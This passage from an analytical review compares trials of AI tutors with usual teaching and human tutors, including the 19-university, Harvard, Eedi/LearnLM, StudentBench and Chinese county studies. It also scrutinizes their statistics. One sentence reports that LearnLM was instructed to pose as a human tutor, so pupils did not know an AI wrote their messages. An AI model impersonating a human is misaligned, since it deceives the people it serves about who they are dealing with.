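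### Instructors' own designs at 19 universities

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors decide what the AI would do. The trial ran over three terms, from spring 2025 to spring 2026, in quantitative subjects such as statistics, optimization and data analytics. It enrolled 42 instructors and 7,200 students, in about equal numbers of graduate and undergraduate classes.

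Eligible instructors had taught the course before and had not yet built AI into it. Before the lottery, each submitted a plan for using AI and named the exam scores that would measure learning. The plan had to go beyond what students could already do with a chatbot. For example, a homework assistant supplied with the course materials would qualify, but permission to use ChatGPT on homework would not.

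The researchers then grouped classes by subject and level, mostly in twos and threes, and randomly assigned about half of each group to start using AI at once. The rest had to wait at least one term. Of the 50 classes randomized, 29 started at once and 21 waited. Instructors received the same technical support and could attend the same meetings whether they started at once or waited, and every instructor who waited used AI the next time they taught the course.

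The most common design helped students find their way around the course and explained its material (25 of 30 classes). Many instructors built coaches that asked questions without giving away the answer (19 classes) or tutors for practice and exam preparation (18 classes). In one class, students had to question a simulated factory owner to learn the details of a business problem. In another, they defended an investment decision to a sceptical simulated analyst. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before seeing an answer.

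Classes with these aids scored 0.26 standard deviations (SD) higher on exams taken without AI (plausible range 0.02 to 0.51). An analysis of individual students' scores gives a difference of 0.32 SD (0.06 to 0.59). Engagement and satisfaction did not detectably change.

The lower estimate, 0.26 SD, is safer because it uses class averages that include every student. The higher estimate uses individual scores. Under the trial's ethics rules, instructors removed the scores of students in the AI classes who did not agree to share them, on average about a fifth of a class. If weaker students refused more often, the remaining scores would make the AI classes look better than they were.

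### Comparing each class with its own past

With so few classes, a lottery can easily give one group the better students or the easier exams. Li and colleagues reduced this problem with a difference-in-differences comparison. For each class they collected exam scores from earlier terms in which the same instructor had taught the same course, and compared the changes:

effect = (AI classes now − AI classes before) − (other classes now − other classes before)

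Suppose the average exam score in a hard course rises from 70 to 74 when the instructor introduces AI, while the average in an easier course without AI slips from 80 to 79. Comparing only this year's scores would suggest that AI lowered scores by 5 marks (74 − 79). Comparing the changes gives a gain of 5 marks, because the hard course improved by 4 while the other fell by 1. This comparison cancels out any lasting difference between the courses or their instructors, including how strictly each instructor grades. It also removes anything that affected all the classes, such as students everywhere getting better at using chatbots.

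This method protects a trial against the kind of chance imbalance that may have produced the Maryland result. It assumes that, without the AI aids, scores in both groups of classes would have changed by the same amount. Random assignment makes that assumption much more believable than if keen instructors had chosen when to start. The method can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of anything else that changed only in the AI classes when the AI was introduced.

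Two such changes are plausible. The instructors knew which group they were in, and instructors usually write their own exams. An instructor who had spent months on an AI tutor could unintentionally write questions closer to what the tutor had covered. Most of the paper's authors designed AI aids for the trial, so many had an interest in the outcome. Some aids also generated practice questions modelled on the exam, and one student praised getting problems "close to the ones I could expect on the exam". Such practice is useful, but it may raise scores on this exam more than it improves knowledge of statistics.

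The second change was that instructors reviewed their courses and decided what students should practise when they introduced the AI aid. Spending the same hours writing exercises by hand might also have raised scores. Classes without AI carried on as before, so the trial measures the combined effect of the AI and the redesign.

### What the researchers left out

The learning result is based on 4,768 of the 7,200 students. The trial covered 67 class-terms (one class in one term), but Li and colleagues excluded 23 of them from the analysis of exam scores. They compared the remaining 44 with 57 earlier terms.

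| Reason for exclusion | Class-terms |
|---|---|
| Students could have used AI during the exam | 10 |
| Major change to the curriculum or assessment | 6 |
| Change of instructor | 4 |
| Little or no use of the planned AI | 2 |
| Class missed the lottery by mistake | 1 |

The researchers had registered rules in advance for excluding classes with a new instructor or a changed curriculum, because past scores in those classes would be no guide to present ones. Ideally, the analysis would have kept the two classes that barely used their AI, since random assignment makes groups comparable only as they were originally assigned. A second analysis that included these two classes gave similar results.

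The largest exclusion, of ten class-terms, calls for more caution because the researchers had not registered it. They had not foreseen that some instructors would rely on honour codes to keep AI out of exams, so they decided to keep only exams that students took in person under supervision, mostly on paper. This is the right rule for measuring learning, but researchers who choose a rule late can choose the one that favours their hypothesis, even unintentionally. An estimate that included the ten class-terms would show how much the result depends on the rule.

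### Explaining the disagreement

| | Maryland | 19 universities |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of random assignment | Instructor | Class, with a few exceptions |
| Number assigned | 15 with the assistant, 15 without | 29 to start at once, 21 to wait |
| AI | One assistant for all courses | Each instructor's own design |
| Subjects | Sciences, humanities, social sciences, education | Applied quantitative subjects |
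| Main outcome | Final course grade | Supervised exam without AI |
| Effect | −0.29 SD; −0.37 SD within the same course | +0.26 SD; +0.32 SD from individual scores |

The two trials measured different outcomes. A final course grade usually combines exams with homework, quizzes and participation. Students can do much of that work with AI, so the grade is partly a measure of assisted performance, and it also rewards handing things in. Suppose exams count for 60 percent of a grade, and an AI tool raises exam scores by 4 marks while students skip enough quizzes to lose 10 marks on the rest:

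0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6

The final grade falls even though the students know more. Grading on a curve can also hide a change in learning, because the instructor gives out about the same marks however much the class has learned. For this reason, Li and colleagues accepted only uncurved scores.

The Maryland trial does not show that students learned less. But the trials' different outcome measures cannot fully explain their different results, because participation fell sharply at Maryland and hardly changed in the other trial. Supervised exam scores from the Maryland courses would show whether any of the loss remains when participation and homework are excluded.

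Li and colleagues favour another explanation, that AI helps when instructors design it for their own classes and fails when researchers or administrators impose one tool on everyone. The results of both trials fit this view. Maryland students had a chat window they could ignore, while many instructors in the other trial built AI into quizzes, cases and simulations that were part of the course. The view also fits Gallegos's finding in Chile that advice on how to study with a course chatbot raised exam grades.

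But neither trial randomly assigned who designed the AI, so the difference between them could have many other causes. The contrast is also weaker than it sounds, because Maryland's instructors could select the materials, choose the mode and adjust their teaching to what students asked, although most left the default in place. In interviews about the instructor-designed aids, 13 of 25 instructors described student use that was uneven or depended on the setting, and one said students ignored the AI unless it earned them bonus points or was tied to a course requirement. If a university told its instructors to design their own tools without the regular meetings and technical help that these instructors had, it might get something closer to Maryland's result.

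The paper also says that its gains contradict the negative estimates in the other major studies of AI in education, including the Turkish trial. This claim is too strong, because the loss in the Turkish trial came from GPT Base, not the guarded GPT Tutor. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who helped run the Turkish trial, also co-wrote the 19-university study. The two results are easy to reconcile, because most of the instructors' designs made students attempt the work first, much as GPT Tutor did.

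Volunteering alone explains little, since both trials recruited instructors who wanted to take part. The lottery came after they volunteered, so both groups included keen instructors. Volunteering does limit how far the results apply. The instructors at the 19 universities had to write a plan and were willing to build software for their students, which is more than the Maryland trial required. Their results may not carry over to instructors who adopt an AI tutor because a dean requires it.

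The trials also covered different subjects. Statistics and optimization have many practice problems with answers that an AI can check, and students in the 19-university trial most often praised the practice. An assistant may help less in a literature seminar. At Maryland, according to Bartanen, students used the assistant almost entirely in one or two science or technology courses. This could explain why it did little good in other courses, but not why grades fell in classes where hardly anyone opened it.

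Chance could account for part of the gap. A loss of 0.29 SD that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance implies a standard error of about 0.16 SD, and the standard error in the 19-university trial was 0.12. The two estimates are 0.55 SD apart, and the standard error of that difference is roughly:

√(0.16² + 0.12²) = 0.20 SD

A gap of nearly three standard errors would rarely arise by chance if both trials measured the same effect. But standard errors estimated from a few dozen classes are uncertain and often too small. Li and colleagues applied a correction for this problem.

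Both estimates are also more likely to be too large than too small. The class-level result at the 19 universities was 0.26 SD, just above the roughly 0.25 needed for statistical significance. At Maryland, the threshold for all courses was about 0.31. The typical education program in Kraft's collection has an effect of 0.10 SD. If the true effects were that size, any statistically significant estimate from these trials would be at least two and a half times too large.

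## Trials that compare AI tutors with human teaching

In both university trials, the classes without AI carried on as usual, so the results depend partly on how good the usual teaching was. Suppose that students average 40 out of 100 on a test if they don't study, 55 after an hour with a textbook, 57 after an hour with a human tutor and 65 after an excellent lesson. If an AI tutor brings them to 57, a headline writer could correctly report that it beats no study by 17 marks, beats the textbook by 2, matches the human tutor or falls 8 marks short of the excellent lesson.

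### A physics lesson at Harvard

In autumn 2023, Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with active learning, in which students work on problems in class under an instructor's guidance instead of listening to a lecture (*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, 2025). This was a demanding comparison because active learning has a strong record, according to the blog post *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025). In the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), Miller also described the course as already "very, very well taught".

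The 194 students took part in a crossover trial, in which each group received both kinds of lesson. In the first week, one group studied surface tension at home with the AI tutor while the other studied it in class. The next week the groups swapped and studied fluid flow. Everyone took a short test before and after each lesson. As in Samani and Pan's homework experiment, the swap means that a stronger group can't easily explain the result. An easier topic can't easily explain it either, because one group studied each topic with the tutor and the other studied it in class.

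Students averaged 4.4 points on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. The often-quoted claim that they learned twice as much compares gains, not scores. If b is the average score before the lesson, then:

gain with AI ÷ gain in class = (4.4 − b) ÷ (3.6 − b)

This ratio equals 2 when b is 2.8, which means students gained about 1.6 points with the AI and 0.8 in class. "Double" therefore refers to a lead of 0.8 points on a short test. The ratio also depends heavily on how much students gained in class. If they had gained 0.4 points more there, the gain with the AI would have been only 1.3 times the gain in class.

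*AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* puts the lead in the 2024 preprint at 0.63 standard deviations (SD). Shimabukuro (2025) gives a range of 0.73 to 1.3 SD for the published version. Both are far above what Kraft calls large, but the trial had features that tend to produce large effects. It was small, students took the tests immediately, and, as Potkalitsky notes in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?*, the researchers wrote those tests to cover the same material as the tutor.

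The AI lesson also seems to have been quicker. Liang, in *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, reports a median of 49 minutes with the AI, compared with an assumed 60 minutes in class. Because the class time was not measured, the time saved is uncertain.

Unlike a general chatbot, the tutor had the correct solutions, gave help one step at a time and made students attempt a problem before it explained anything. Students could also work at their own pace, which they can't do in a class. Web pages with the same problems and step-by-step solutions might have produced part of the gain without AI, and a comparison group using such pages would have shown how much.

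The students worked at home, but at scheduled times and with proctors watching over Zoom, according to The Hechinger Report. The trial therefore measures what the tutor does for students who use it. Most of the remedial students in Tennessee, by contrast, seldom wrote to their tutor. Kestin and colleagues recommend using the tutor to introduce new material before class, which would free class time for harder work. They do not recommend it as a replacement for teachers.

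### An AI tutor with a human checking its messages

A human tutor working with one student is a closer match for an AI tutor than a class, which has to move at one pace. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) compared human and AI tutors in a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. The pupils already used Eedi, a mathematics website with short multiple-choice units, for an hour a week. For seven weeks, a pupil who got the first question of a unit wrong received help straight away.

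The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get a written hint matched to their wrong answer, and 74 to chat with a tutor. Each time a pupil in the chat group needed help, the website randomly connected them to either a human tutor alone or LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini trained for teaching. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

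| Correct answers after help | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one question in the same unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The bottom row is the best measure of learning because it tests pupils on a new topic before they have had any help with it. The choice of test greatly affects the size of the measured benefit. Human tutors beat written hints by about 26 percentage points when pupils retried the same question, but by only 4.6 points on the next topic.

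LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next topic was 5.5 points. Given the data and the researchers' statistical assumptions, there is a 95 percent chance that the true difference lies between −1.4 and +12.4 points (the 95 percent credible interval), and a 93.6 percent chance that LearnLM was better by any amount. This is decent evidence that the supervised AI was no worse than a human tutor, and weaker evidence that it was better.

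The comparison also leaves out pupils who did not start the next unit on the same day. It includes about 75 percent of sessions with a human tutor and 70 percent of those with LearnLM. The difference could be due to chance, but if LearnLM's questions made less patient pupils stop for the day, the results from those who carried on would make LearnLM look better than it was.

The researchers' figure of over 99.9 percent overstates how secure the comparison with hints is. They assigned pupils rather than single sessions to hints or tutoring, but their analysis seems to treat repeated answers from one pupil as independent. They also counted a session as hints if the pupil cancelled it before a tutor replied, which could have moved less motivated pupils' results into the hints group.

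The human tutors approved 74.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. A review found only five factual errors, so LearnLM would rarely have told pupils something false even without supervision. The tutors changed the other quarter of the drafts, most often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood. One tutor recalled pupils who "just got frustrated" and lost interest.

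A quarter of messages affects far more than a quarter of conversations. If each message had the same independent chance of approval, the chance that a conversation of eight messages would need no changes is:

0.744⁸ ≈ 0.09

Edits probably cluster in difficult conversations, so more than 9 percent of conversations would go unedited. Even so, many pupils would have had a different conversation without the supervisor. Some edits only removed an emoji, but others let a bored pupil move on. The trial can't show what would have happened to the 66.2 percent without those edits. In Sierra Leone, no tutor checked each of Gemini's messages, but that trial used ordinary lessons as the comparison.

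Pupils also did not know when LearnLM was drafting the messages, because it was instructed to pose as a human tutor and the chat looked the same either way. Pupils may put in less effort when they know that no person is reading, which would be a problem for an openly automated tutor.

### Showing that two tutors are equally good

A small trial can miss a large difference, so finding no significant difference between an AI tutor and a human one does not show that they are equally good. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* describes a trial of this kind, in which 41 medical students learned from an AI tutor and 41 from a human expert. With groups this small, chance typically moves the difference between them by about 0.22 SD. Even if both groups had scored exactly the same, the 90 percent interval for the difference would have run from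 about −0.37 to +0.37 SD, so either tutor could still have been much better. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four small studies of surgical training and found AI slightly ahead on experts' ratings, though the reviewers had little confidence in the result.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the tutors differ by at least a set margin until the data rule this out. The researchers choose the margin, which is the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then test separately whether the AI could be worse or better by that much or more. If they reject both possibilities at the 5 percent level, they call the tutors equivalent. This requires the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference to fall within the margin in both directions. Equivalence is harder to establish in a small trial, even though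 a small trial is more likely to find no significant difference.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to tutoring for the GRE, a US graduate school admissions exam. The 2,383 participants, mostly aged 18 to 24, took a 27-question test in mathematics (Quantitative) or English (Verbal), and 86 took both. After reviewing their mistakes for five minutes, they spent an hour with an AI tutor, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated educational videos. They then took a second test with new questions and no AI.

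The 13 AI tutors in each section of the exam were general-purpose models with short instructions. The human tutors had written GRE questions professionally or had taught GRE preparation for at least five years. Both kinds of tutor saw the student's mistakes on the first test but did not see the second test.

The margin was 0.25 SD of the learning gains, or about 4 percentage points:

| Section | AI gain minus human gain, in points | 90% interval | Margin | Equivalent? |
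|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | +0.88 | −1.80 to +3.56 | ±4.14 | Yes |
| Verbal | −2.19 | −4.31 to −0.07 | ±3.89 | Not shown |
| Both | −0.58 | −2.18 to +1.03 | ±4.09 | Yes |

The overall interval is well inside the margin. The interval for Verbal extends below the margin and is entirely below zero, so the human tutors were probably better in that section. The overall result partly reflects averaging a small AI lead in mathematics with a human lead in Verbal. But a direct test of whether the human advantage differed between the sections was inconclusive.

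The equivalence margin is generous. Human tutoring raised scores by 7.04 points more than the videos did, so an AI tutor that did 4.09 points worse than human tutors would have given students less than half of that benefit, yet fallen only just outside the margin. The data are more reassuring, since even the bottom of the interval, −2.18, would mean the AI tutor provided over two-thirds of the human benefit.

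### How secure the GRE result is

The AI group had 2,139 sessions and the human group had 140. Nine human tutors taught in each section, and because some tutors and students appeared in both sections, 102 of the 140 sessions belonged to one connected cluster. As at Maryland, there is less independent evidence than the number of students would suggest. Northcutt and colleagues adjusted for this, but they then had to estimate the margin of error from the equivalent of fewer than two independent pieces of information, so it could be badly wrong.

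As a rough check, treating sessions as independent rather than clustered gives a standard error of about 1.3 points and a 90 percent interval of about −2.7 to +1.6 for both sections together. That interval is wider than the published one but still well inside the margin. The overall result also held when the researchers left out students who took both sections, or any one human tutor. But in a simpler analysis that grouped sessions by tutor and did not adjust for starting scores, neither section on its own showed equivalence.

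The researchers also excluded 186 AI sessions in which students had sent too few messages or tried too few practice problems. Excluding them could have biased the result in the AI's favor, but restoring nearly all of them moved the estimated difference only from −0.58 to −0.43. All participants received $50 and had to stay for the full hour, so low take-up could hardly affect the result as it does in schools.

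Students with AI tutors improved by about 14 points, and students who watched videos improved by 7.8. The video group presumably improved because they had reviewed their mistakes and knew what to expect. The AI tutors' contribution was 6.15 points, which is between one and two more correct answers out of 27, or about 0.3 standard deviations of the scores on the first test. Without the video group, the tutors' effect would have looked about twice as large.

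The trial can't show whether the hour of tutoring was better than an hour with a practice book because, as Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge, no group worked through GRE problems alone. If such a group had also gained 14 points, the AI and human tutors would still have been equivalent, but neither would have been worth paying for. The second test came straight after the session, so the trial also can't show whether students with a human tutor remember more, or study harder, a month later.

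*StudentBench* reports that an hour of tutoring by Gemma 4 31B, a small Google model whose weights anyone can download, cost 6.7 cents to run, against an assumed $75 for a human tutor. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that each point gained was 918 times cheaper with Gemma. Counting only the gain beyond the video group's lowers this to about 840, so the choice of baseline makes little difference. The evidence that Gemma matched the human tutors is weaker. Gemma passed the equivalence test narrowly, and it was one of twelve tutors tested without any correction for the number of tests. But at a price difference this large, Gemma could be much less effective than a human tutor and still be the better value for many students.

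### Changing one part of a tutor

An AI tutor differs from a human one in knowledge, patience, speed and much else, so a trial comparing the two would not show which of these differences caused the result. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead compared two versions of the Python tutor that two of the Turkish trial's researchers helped to test. Students at ten Taipei high schools took a five-month programming course with identical lessons and the same guarded chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned individual students to get practice problems either in a fixed order, from easy to hard, or in an order that an algorithm chose for each of them.

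The algorithm estimates how well a student already knows the material, how fast they are learning and how far they could get. After each problem, it updates these estimates using the number of serious attempts the student made and the quality of their questions to the chatbot, both judged by a language model. It then simulates many possible sequences of easier and harder problems, picks the one that should teach the student most, and sets the first problem in it.

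On an in-person written exam without devices, students with the personalized order scored 0.15 SD higher (standard error 0.07). The two groups solved almost the same number of problems, so the order very probably caused the gain. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants. Those excluded included students who dropped out or whom staff flagged for cheating, but losses were similar in both groups.

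Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.01 SD). This makes sense if a fixed order works badly mainly for people who learn at an unusual pace, but the gap of 0.21 SD could be chance, since its standard error is about 0.14 SD.

Chung and colleagues stress that the gain required no extra teaching time. But students who received problems in a personalized order spent longer on the practice website and made more attempts, and this extra practice accounts for essentially the whole effect in the statistical analysis. The algorithm may have helped mostly by giving students problems they were willing to keep working on. However, the researchers did not randomize study time, and students may have stayed longer because they were learning more.

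Both groups had the tutor, so this gain could have appeared even if the tutor left students worse off than a textbook would have. But for a company that has already built a tutor, this is the more useful comparison because it identifies a change worth making.

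## Records of students' own use of AI over several years

In most of these trials, researchers or teachers chose the AI tool, and the longest trial ran for two years. Outside trials, students choose their own chatbot and use it at home throughout their school years. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, explains that this use is hard to study because researchers can rarely see what children do at home or link it to their test results. It is also hard to study because no one could keep chatbots from a randomly chosen half of a country's teenagers for years.

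Some researchers use records that schools and learning websites already keep. These cover more students over longer periods than randomized trials do, but nobody assigned the AI at random.

### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) analyzed 30 months of records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90 percent of all secondary students in one county in central China. The local education bureau supplied their scores on monthly closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects. It also supplied their homework scores from a digital platform, which recorded when students opened and submitted each assignment.

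In June 2025 the bureau asked the students when they had first used generative AI. About 80 percent had used it by then, up from almost none in 2022, mostly through Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

Strömberg and colleagues express all scores as a percentage of the average among students not yet using AI. Six to ten months after students started using it, their homework scores were 18 percent higher and their exam scores 20 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45. The exam loss was small in the first month, grew for about six months and then levelled off. The average loss over all months since starting was only 13 percent because many students had started recently.

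The most likely explanation for this effect is that students delegated their homework to AI. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent finished their assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than almost all non-users. These students scored high on homework and very low on exams. AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well on exams as non-users who took equally long. These slower users had been about average before they started using AI, so they were not simply the best students. But they may have differed in other ways, such as having stricter parents, and Strömberg and colleagues warn against treating the link between homework time and exam scores as causal.

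The time saved, 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week or about 6 percent of total study time, also seems too small to explain a 20 percent fall in exam scores. However, students may have delegated other schoolwork too, and an hour of practice may teach more than an average hour in class. Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, adds that the platform measures homework time only indirectly and that little is known about the quality of the exams.

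### Comparing students who started at different times

The estimates come from a difference-in-differences comparison, the method that Li and colleagues used at the 19 universities. In China, students started using AI in different months, so the calculation takes more steps. Strömberg and colleagues first group students by the month in which they started. For each group and each later month, they calculate:

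effect = (group's score now − group's score just before starting) − (never-users' score now − never-users' score in that same earlier month)

Suppose students who started using AI in October averaged 101 in September and 82 in April, while students who never used AI went from 100 to 101. The estimated effect six months after starting is (82 − 101) − (101 − 100) = −20. The researchers repeat this for students who started in November, comparing October with May, and so on. They then average the groups' estimates for each number of months since starting.

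Simpler versions of the method partly compare new users with students who started earlier. If the earlier users' scores are still falling, this comparison makes the new users' losses look too small. Comparing new users only with students who never used AI avoids this problem.

At the 19 universities, a lottery made it plausible that both groups would have changed in the same way without AI, but in China the students chose whether to use AI.

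### Why students started using AI

In the ten months before they started using AI, the students who turned to it had almost the same average score as students who never used it. If they had turned to AI because they were already falling behind, their scores should have started to drop before they used it.

This check would miss a problem that arose in the same month. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents who leave to work in another region, whose child might then start using AI and also do worse at school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such problems almost never lower scores this much, since only five students without AI saw their scores fall by more than 20 percent over six months. Also, four in five students started using AI, which is far too many for family crises to explain.

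Five is strangely low, however, because among thousands of teenagers followed for up to three years, one would expect more to fall seriously ill or stop studying. Some students presumably also used AI but denied it, especially as their teachers had sent them the survey, and their scores should have fallen like other users'. The data separate users from non-users more cleanly than self-reports usually do.

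About a fifth of the sample never used AI. These students were otherwise similar to the users, and in September 2022 they averaged 98.5 on the exams, compared with 99.3 for future users. Their scores did not depend on how many of their classmates used AI, so there is no sign that their classmates' use lowered them. Differences in exam difficulty between schools cannot explain the result, because a county-wide exam showed a loss of 23 percent.

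One of the published checks is uninformative. Strömberg and colleagues repeated the analysis with a larger comparison group that included students who had not started using AI yet, but every estimate and standard error matches the original to two decimal places. Different groups would be very unlikely to produce such closely matching results, so the software may have run the same comparison twice.

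### Doubtful dates and subjects

The starting dates depend on students' memory, although teachers asked them to look up when they had registered for each app. If students had reported dates that were too late, their scores would have started to drop before the reported date, but no such drop appeared. If they reported dates that were too early, the loss would seem to build up more slowly than it did.

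The earliest reported start dates are the hardest to believe. In early 2023, students who had used AI for five months showed a loss of about 25 percent in exam marks, compared with 16 percent for such students in June 2025. The early group reported starting in autumn 2022, but ChatGPT came out at the end of that November and was banned in mainland China, and Doubao did not appear until August 2023. A few students may have reached ChatGPT through a VPN, but they seem unlikely to have delegated enough homework by early 2023 to lose that much. Something else may have lowered this small group's scores. This doubt weakens the claim that the harm has shrunk as students and teachers adapted, but it doesn't undermine the results for the many students who started in late 2024 or 2025.

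The results by subject are also puzzling. The largest losses, averaging 27 percent, were in social science subjects such as politics and geography. Yet only 30 to 40 percent of students said they used AI for any subject other than mathematics and English, which is at most half of all AI users. If only those students had lost marks in a social science subject, their average loss would have been:

27 ÷ 0.5 = 54 percent

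A loss that large is implausible. Perhaps students who delegated their mathematics homework also studied less geography, or underreported their AI use. But we would also expect lower scores in every subject, including those where students used AI little, if something other than AI was partly responsible.

Students who reported using AI for at most an hour a week lost 5 percent, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30 percent. This is consistent with AI causing harm, but it could also be that students who were losing interest in school used AI more.

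### Slow losses on entrance exams

At the end of grades 9 and 12, Chinese students take entrance exams for high school and college. Experts from outside the school write and mark them. In June 2025, AI users scored about 7 percent lower on these exams than they would have without AI. Their loss on the monthly exams was roughly twice as large, at 14 percent in grade 9 and 11 percent in grade 12. Among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, the loss was 24 percent on the high-school exam and 18 percent on the college exam.

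Strömberg and colleagues attribute this to what the exams cover. A monthly exam tests recent lessons, but an entrance exam tests several years of work, so a student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of the material without it. If losses build up this slowly, a one-term trial would miss most of the eventual harm.

The two-year losses are larger than this explanation predicts, though. Suppose the high-school exam covers three years of lessons equally, and a student used AI for the last two. Early starters in grade 9 lost 21 percent on the monthly exam, so the expected loss would be:

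(24 ÷ 36) × 21 = 14 percent

The estimate is 24 percent. Gaps in early material may make later lessons harder to follow, which would increase the loss. But students took each exam only once after AI arrived, so those with two years of use are all students who say they started by June 2023, before Doubao existed. Students in the top third on earlier exams also started two to three months sooner than those in the bottom third, and lost more from AI. The estimates therefore can't separate the effect of longer use from differences between early and late starters.

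The estimate of the average loss across all users is more reliable. For the college exam, Strömberg and colleagues compared students' high-school entrance scores from June 2022 and found that students who later used AI had done as well as those who never did.

### Converting 20 percent into standard deviations

The 20 percent loss on monthly exams equals 1.4 SD, while the 17 percent loss in the Turkish trial was only 0.19 SD. The conversion depends on how widely scores are spread:

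loss in SD = loss as a percentage of the average ÷ one SD as a percentage of the average

| | Loss, % of average | One SD, % of average | Loss in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, all subjects averaged | 20 | 15 | 1.4 |
| China, mathematics | 22 | 26 | 0.84 |
| China, English | 17 | 25 | 0.69 |
| Turkey, mathematics | 17 | 86 | 0.19 |

Averaging across subjects explains part of the gap between the Chinese and Turkish results. A student who does badly in physics may do well in history, so students' overall averages vary less than their scores in any one subject. Dividing a loss by this smaller spread makes it larger in standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the Chinese loss is 0.84 SD, a little over four times the Turkish figure rather than about seven.

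Averaging has a surprisingly strong effect here. For n subjects with equal spread and a correlation of r between each pair:

SD of the average = SD of one subject × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

With eight subjects and a typical SD of 29, the SD of the average is about 15 only if the correlation between subjects is about 0.15. The correlation is usually much higher, because students who are good at one school subject tend to be good at others. With a correlation of 0.6, the 20 percent loss would be about 0.9 SD. Exams that vary in difficulty from month to month may have lowered the correlation.

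Most of the remaining gap comes from the spread of scores within mathematics. The Turkish exam had only four hard problems, so luck mattered more and scores varied widely around a low average. That wide spread makes the same loss look smaller when measured in standard deviations.

Strömberg and colleagues stress that their result resembles the Turkish one in percentage terms, but percentages can mislead too, so neither unit shows that the two effects are the same size. The Turkish groups averaged about 32 and 27 out of 100. If the exam had included another 50 marks that every student got, the averages would have been 82 and 77, and the loss would have been 6 percent instead of 17.

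The World Bank compares the 1.4 SD loss with the 0.31 SD gain in the Nigerian trial. A fairer comparison would use only the English results, which were a loss of 0.69 SD in China and a gain of 0.24 SD in Nigeria.

### Word problems and graph problems

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analyzed a decade of records from ALEKS, a mathematics website with more than four million students a year. Instead of relying on students' reports of AI use, they compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving lines and points on the screen. The comparison cancels out any change in students' ability or speed that is the same for both kinds of problem.

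In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31 percent for high school students and 9 percent for middle school students, with no detectable change for fifth-graders. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that older students went from spending about four minutes per word problem to less than three.

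More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS test to place new students in mathematics courses. When students took it unsupervised, the relative time they spent on word problems fell by 12 percent. When they were supervised, it did not change, with a plausible range from −3 to +3 percent. This is good evidence that unsupervised students were using AI.

The evidence that the students learned less is weaker. It comes from supervised retakes of the placement test, in which one question in 30 does not depend on the student's earlier answers. On these questions, the odds of solving a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so if students used to get 80 percent right, their odds were 80 ÷ 20 = 4. Cutting that by a quarter gives 3, or 75 percent right. FutureEd describes the change as a fall from 80 to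 60 percent, but that would cut the odds by more than 60 percent.

The estimate is based on only 6,698 answers, and the plausible range is a 2 to 44 percent fall in the odds. As a check, the researchers repeatedly shuffled which problems counted as word problems. A change at least this large appeared in about 6 of every 100 shuffles, or 3 in 100 when they shuffled only among problems of similar difficulty.

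On unsupervised tests, the odds of solving a word problem rose by 85 percent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI is the only explanation they can identify for why the odds rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. But the two changes could have different causes. Weaker reading skills could have lowered scores on supervised word problems without affecting graph problems, while students used chatbots on the unsupervised tests, which would have hidden their weaker reading.

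The study times and the test results also come from different groups of students, so the records can't show whether the students who rushed their practice later did worse. Colleges may have changed which students they supervised once chatbots became common. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

### Self-selection and grades at universities

Self-selection also complicates university records. In *Argus* (2026), Racovan, May and colleagues describe a program that looks for signs of AI use in programming homework, such as 30 lines of code that appear almost at once. They ran it on homework from six spring terms of a course at Purdue University. The correlation between these signs and scores on supervised written exams was close to zero in 2022 and 2023, −0.45 in 2025 and −0.54 in 2026.

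In 2026, staff judged that 46 percent of students had used AI on their homework. These students averaged 62 percent on the exams, and the others averaged 74 percent. Delegating homework to AI may have kept students from learning to program, but students who found the course hard also had more reason to delegate. The growing correlation between AI use and lower scores does not show which explanation is right, because there was little AI use to detect in the early years. A fall in the whole class's average on equally hard exams would be better evidence that delegation reduced learning.

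The link did not appear in a computer science course described in *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026), where students' self-reported AI use had no linear relationship with their written quiz scores. The course allowed AI and based its quizzes on the homework, which gave students a reason to understand what they handed in.

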